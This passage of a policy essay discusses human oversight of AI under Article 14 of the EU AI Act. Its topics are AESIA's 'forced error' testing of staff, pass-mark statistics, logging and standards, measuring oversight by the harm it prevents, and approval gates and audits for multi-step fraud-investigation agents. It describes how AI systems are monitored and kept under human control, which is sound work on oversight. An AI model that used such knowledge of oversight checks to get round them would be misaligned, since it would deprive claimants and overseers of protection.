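AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that providers include a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Deployers would use it before launch and in training to find out whether their staff notice the errors. In one example, a system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake and correct it. The mode should work only in a test environment, so that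 no false result reaches a real family.

The guide sets no pass mark, though the choice of mark would matter a great deal. If the agency tested an investigator with ten wrong outputs and required seven catches, someone who normally catches only half of errors would still pass about 17 per cent of the time. Requiring eight would lower that to about 5 per cent, but more good investigators would fail by bad luck. The test must also include correct outputs, because an investigator who rejected everything would catch all ten errors.

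A harder problem is that staff know they are taking a test. They will look for errors more carefully than they do in their usual work, especially if the errors are as obvious as an amount of aid that ignores the family's income. A pass therefore shows that someone can catch errors, but not that they usually do. A failure is more informative, because a person who misses obvious errors in a test will probably miss them at work too.

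AESIA also recommends that the system record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. This would make overrides visible and take little effort. In its guide, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when the volume is high, although it accepts that approving every action is often impossible. It is wary of a human on the loop, which it defines as review after the event, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. Baum and Laux's version includes someone who can stop a decision before it takes effect, so part of AESIA's objection doesn't apply to it.

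European standards could give such ideas more legal weight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference. The draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency, and was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as knowledge improves. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect little willingness to pay for it. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist verified by psychologists. This would be better than nothing, but companies that offer an organisational chart as evidence would probably treat the checklist as a formality too.

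The 2026 framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight by the harm it prevents, which points towards a more demanding test. For the benefits agency, this would mean comparing results with and without the investigators. Suppose that without them, the agency would suspend all 300 selected claims, including the 240 honest ones. The investigators clear 200 of the honest claims, but they also clear 15 of the 60 fraudulent ones. If the average fraud costs €2,000, those 15 cost €30,000 a month, or €150 for each household spared a wrongful suspension, before counting salaries.

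Most people would probably call that effective. If the investigators had cleared only 20 honest claims and the same 15 frauds, the cost would be €1,500 per household, and the agency should look for a better arrangement. To get these figures, the agency would have to reinvestigate a sample of claims, including some that the investigators had cleared. This is more work than a forced-error test, but it measures what the oversight achieved for claimants.

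### AI agents that take many steps

So far, the fraud tool has produced one output per claim. An AI agent could also look up tax records, compare addresses, read bank statements, write to an employer, suspend the payment and draft a letter to the claimant. If it takes 40 steps per claim, it takes 400,000 a month. Ten seconds isn't enough to check a bank statement, but even at ten seconds per step, reviewing every step would take about 1,100 hours a month, which is more than the full working time of seven employees.

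Checking only the agent's final report takes less work, but it can miss earlier mistakes. If each step is 99.5 per cent reliable and errors are unrelated, 18 per cent of claims will contain at least one wrong step. Many of these errors will be harmless, and a good agent will correct some of them itself. But if the agent opened the bank records of another person with the same name, its report may be coherent and still be wrong. The investigator therefore has to be able to open the sources behind the report.

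The Commission's draft guidelines address agents under system classification. If linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the whole arrangement counts as one system, even if some parts would be exempt on their own. A provider couldn't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by selling a document sorter, an address checker and a letter writer that work together as a fraud investigator. It would make sense to judge oversight the same way, by whether a person can follow and stop the whole sequence.

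Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every step, so it can accommodate agents better than a rule that requires human approval of each action. The agency could let the agent look up records without approval but require approval before it suspends a payment. If the agent proposes 300 suspensions a month and each approval takes 20 minutes, the agency needs 100 hours of staff time a month. That is manageable, and staff spend the time on decisions where a mistake would hurt a claimant.

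Some less obvious steps need approval too. Article 14 requires that people be able to "reverse" an output where appropriate, but nobody can take back a letter asking an employer whether a claimant has been working secretly. The agency should therefore sort the agent's actions by whether they can be undone as well as by their legal importance. If someone stops the agent after it has suspended a payment but before it has told the claimant, the family loses its money without an explanation. A safe state therefore requires a list of unfinished tasks and a person to complete or reverse them.

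If people approve only selected steps, the rest of the agent's work goes unchecked, and institutional oversight can cover some of that. The agency could examine the complete records of 100 random claims each month. If 2 per cent of all claims contain a serious error, the sample has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Other AI systems could screen the remaining records, although they may miss the same errors as the agent. Green's proposal to require evidence of workable oversight before adoption would suit agents particularly well, because it's much easier to refuse a system than to withdraw one that already does most of the work.

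An institution also has to decide who is responsible for what, so that one investigator is not left to answer for 400,000 steps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models offers a parallel, although it applies to the companies that develop the most powerful models and not to benefits agencies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code divides the management of serious risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. In a benefits agency, the head of payments might own the risk of wrongful suspensions, a separate team might monitor them, and an auditor who answered to neither might check both. The agency's board would oversee the whole arrangement.

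Institutional oversight is weak in that it protects claimants as a group rather than individually. If 2 per cent of 10,000 monthly claims contain serious errors, 200 households are affected, and a sample of 100 claims will include about two of them. The auditors can correct those two and have the agent fixed, but someone still has to find the other 198 and reopen their claims. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend and report a system that presents a risk, but doesn't expressly require them to reconsider decisions the system has already influenced.
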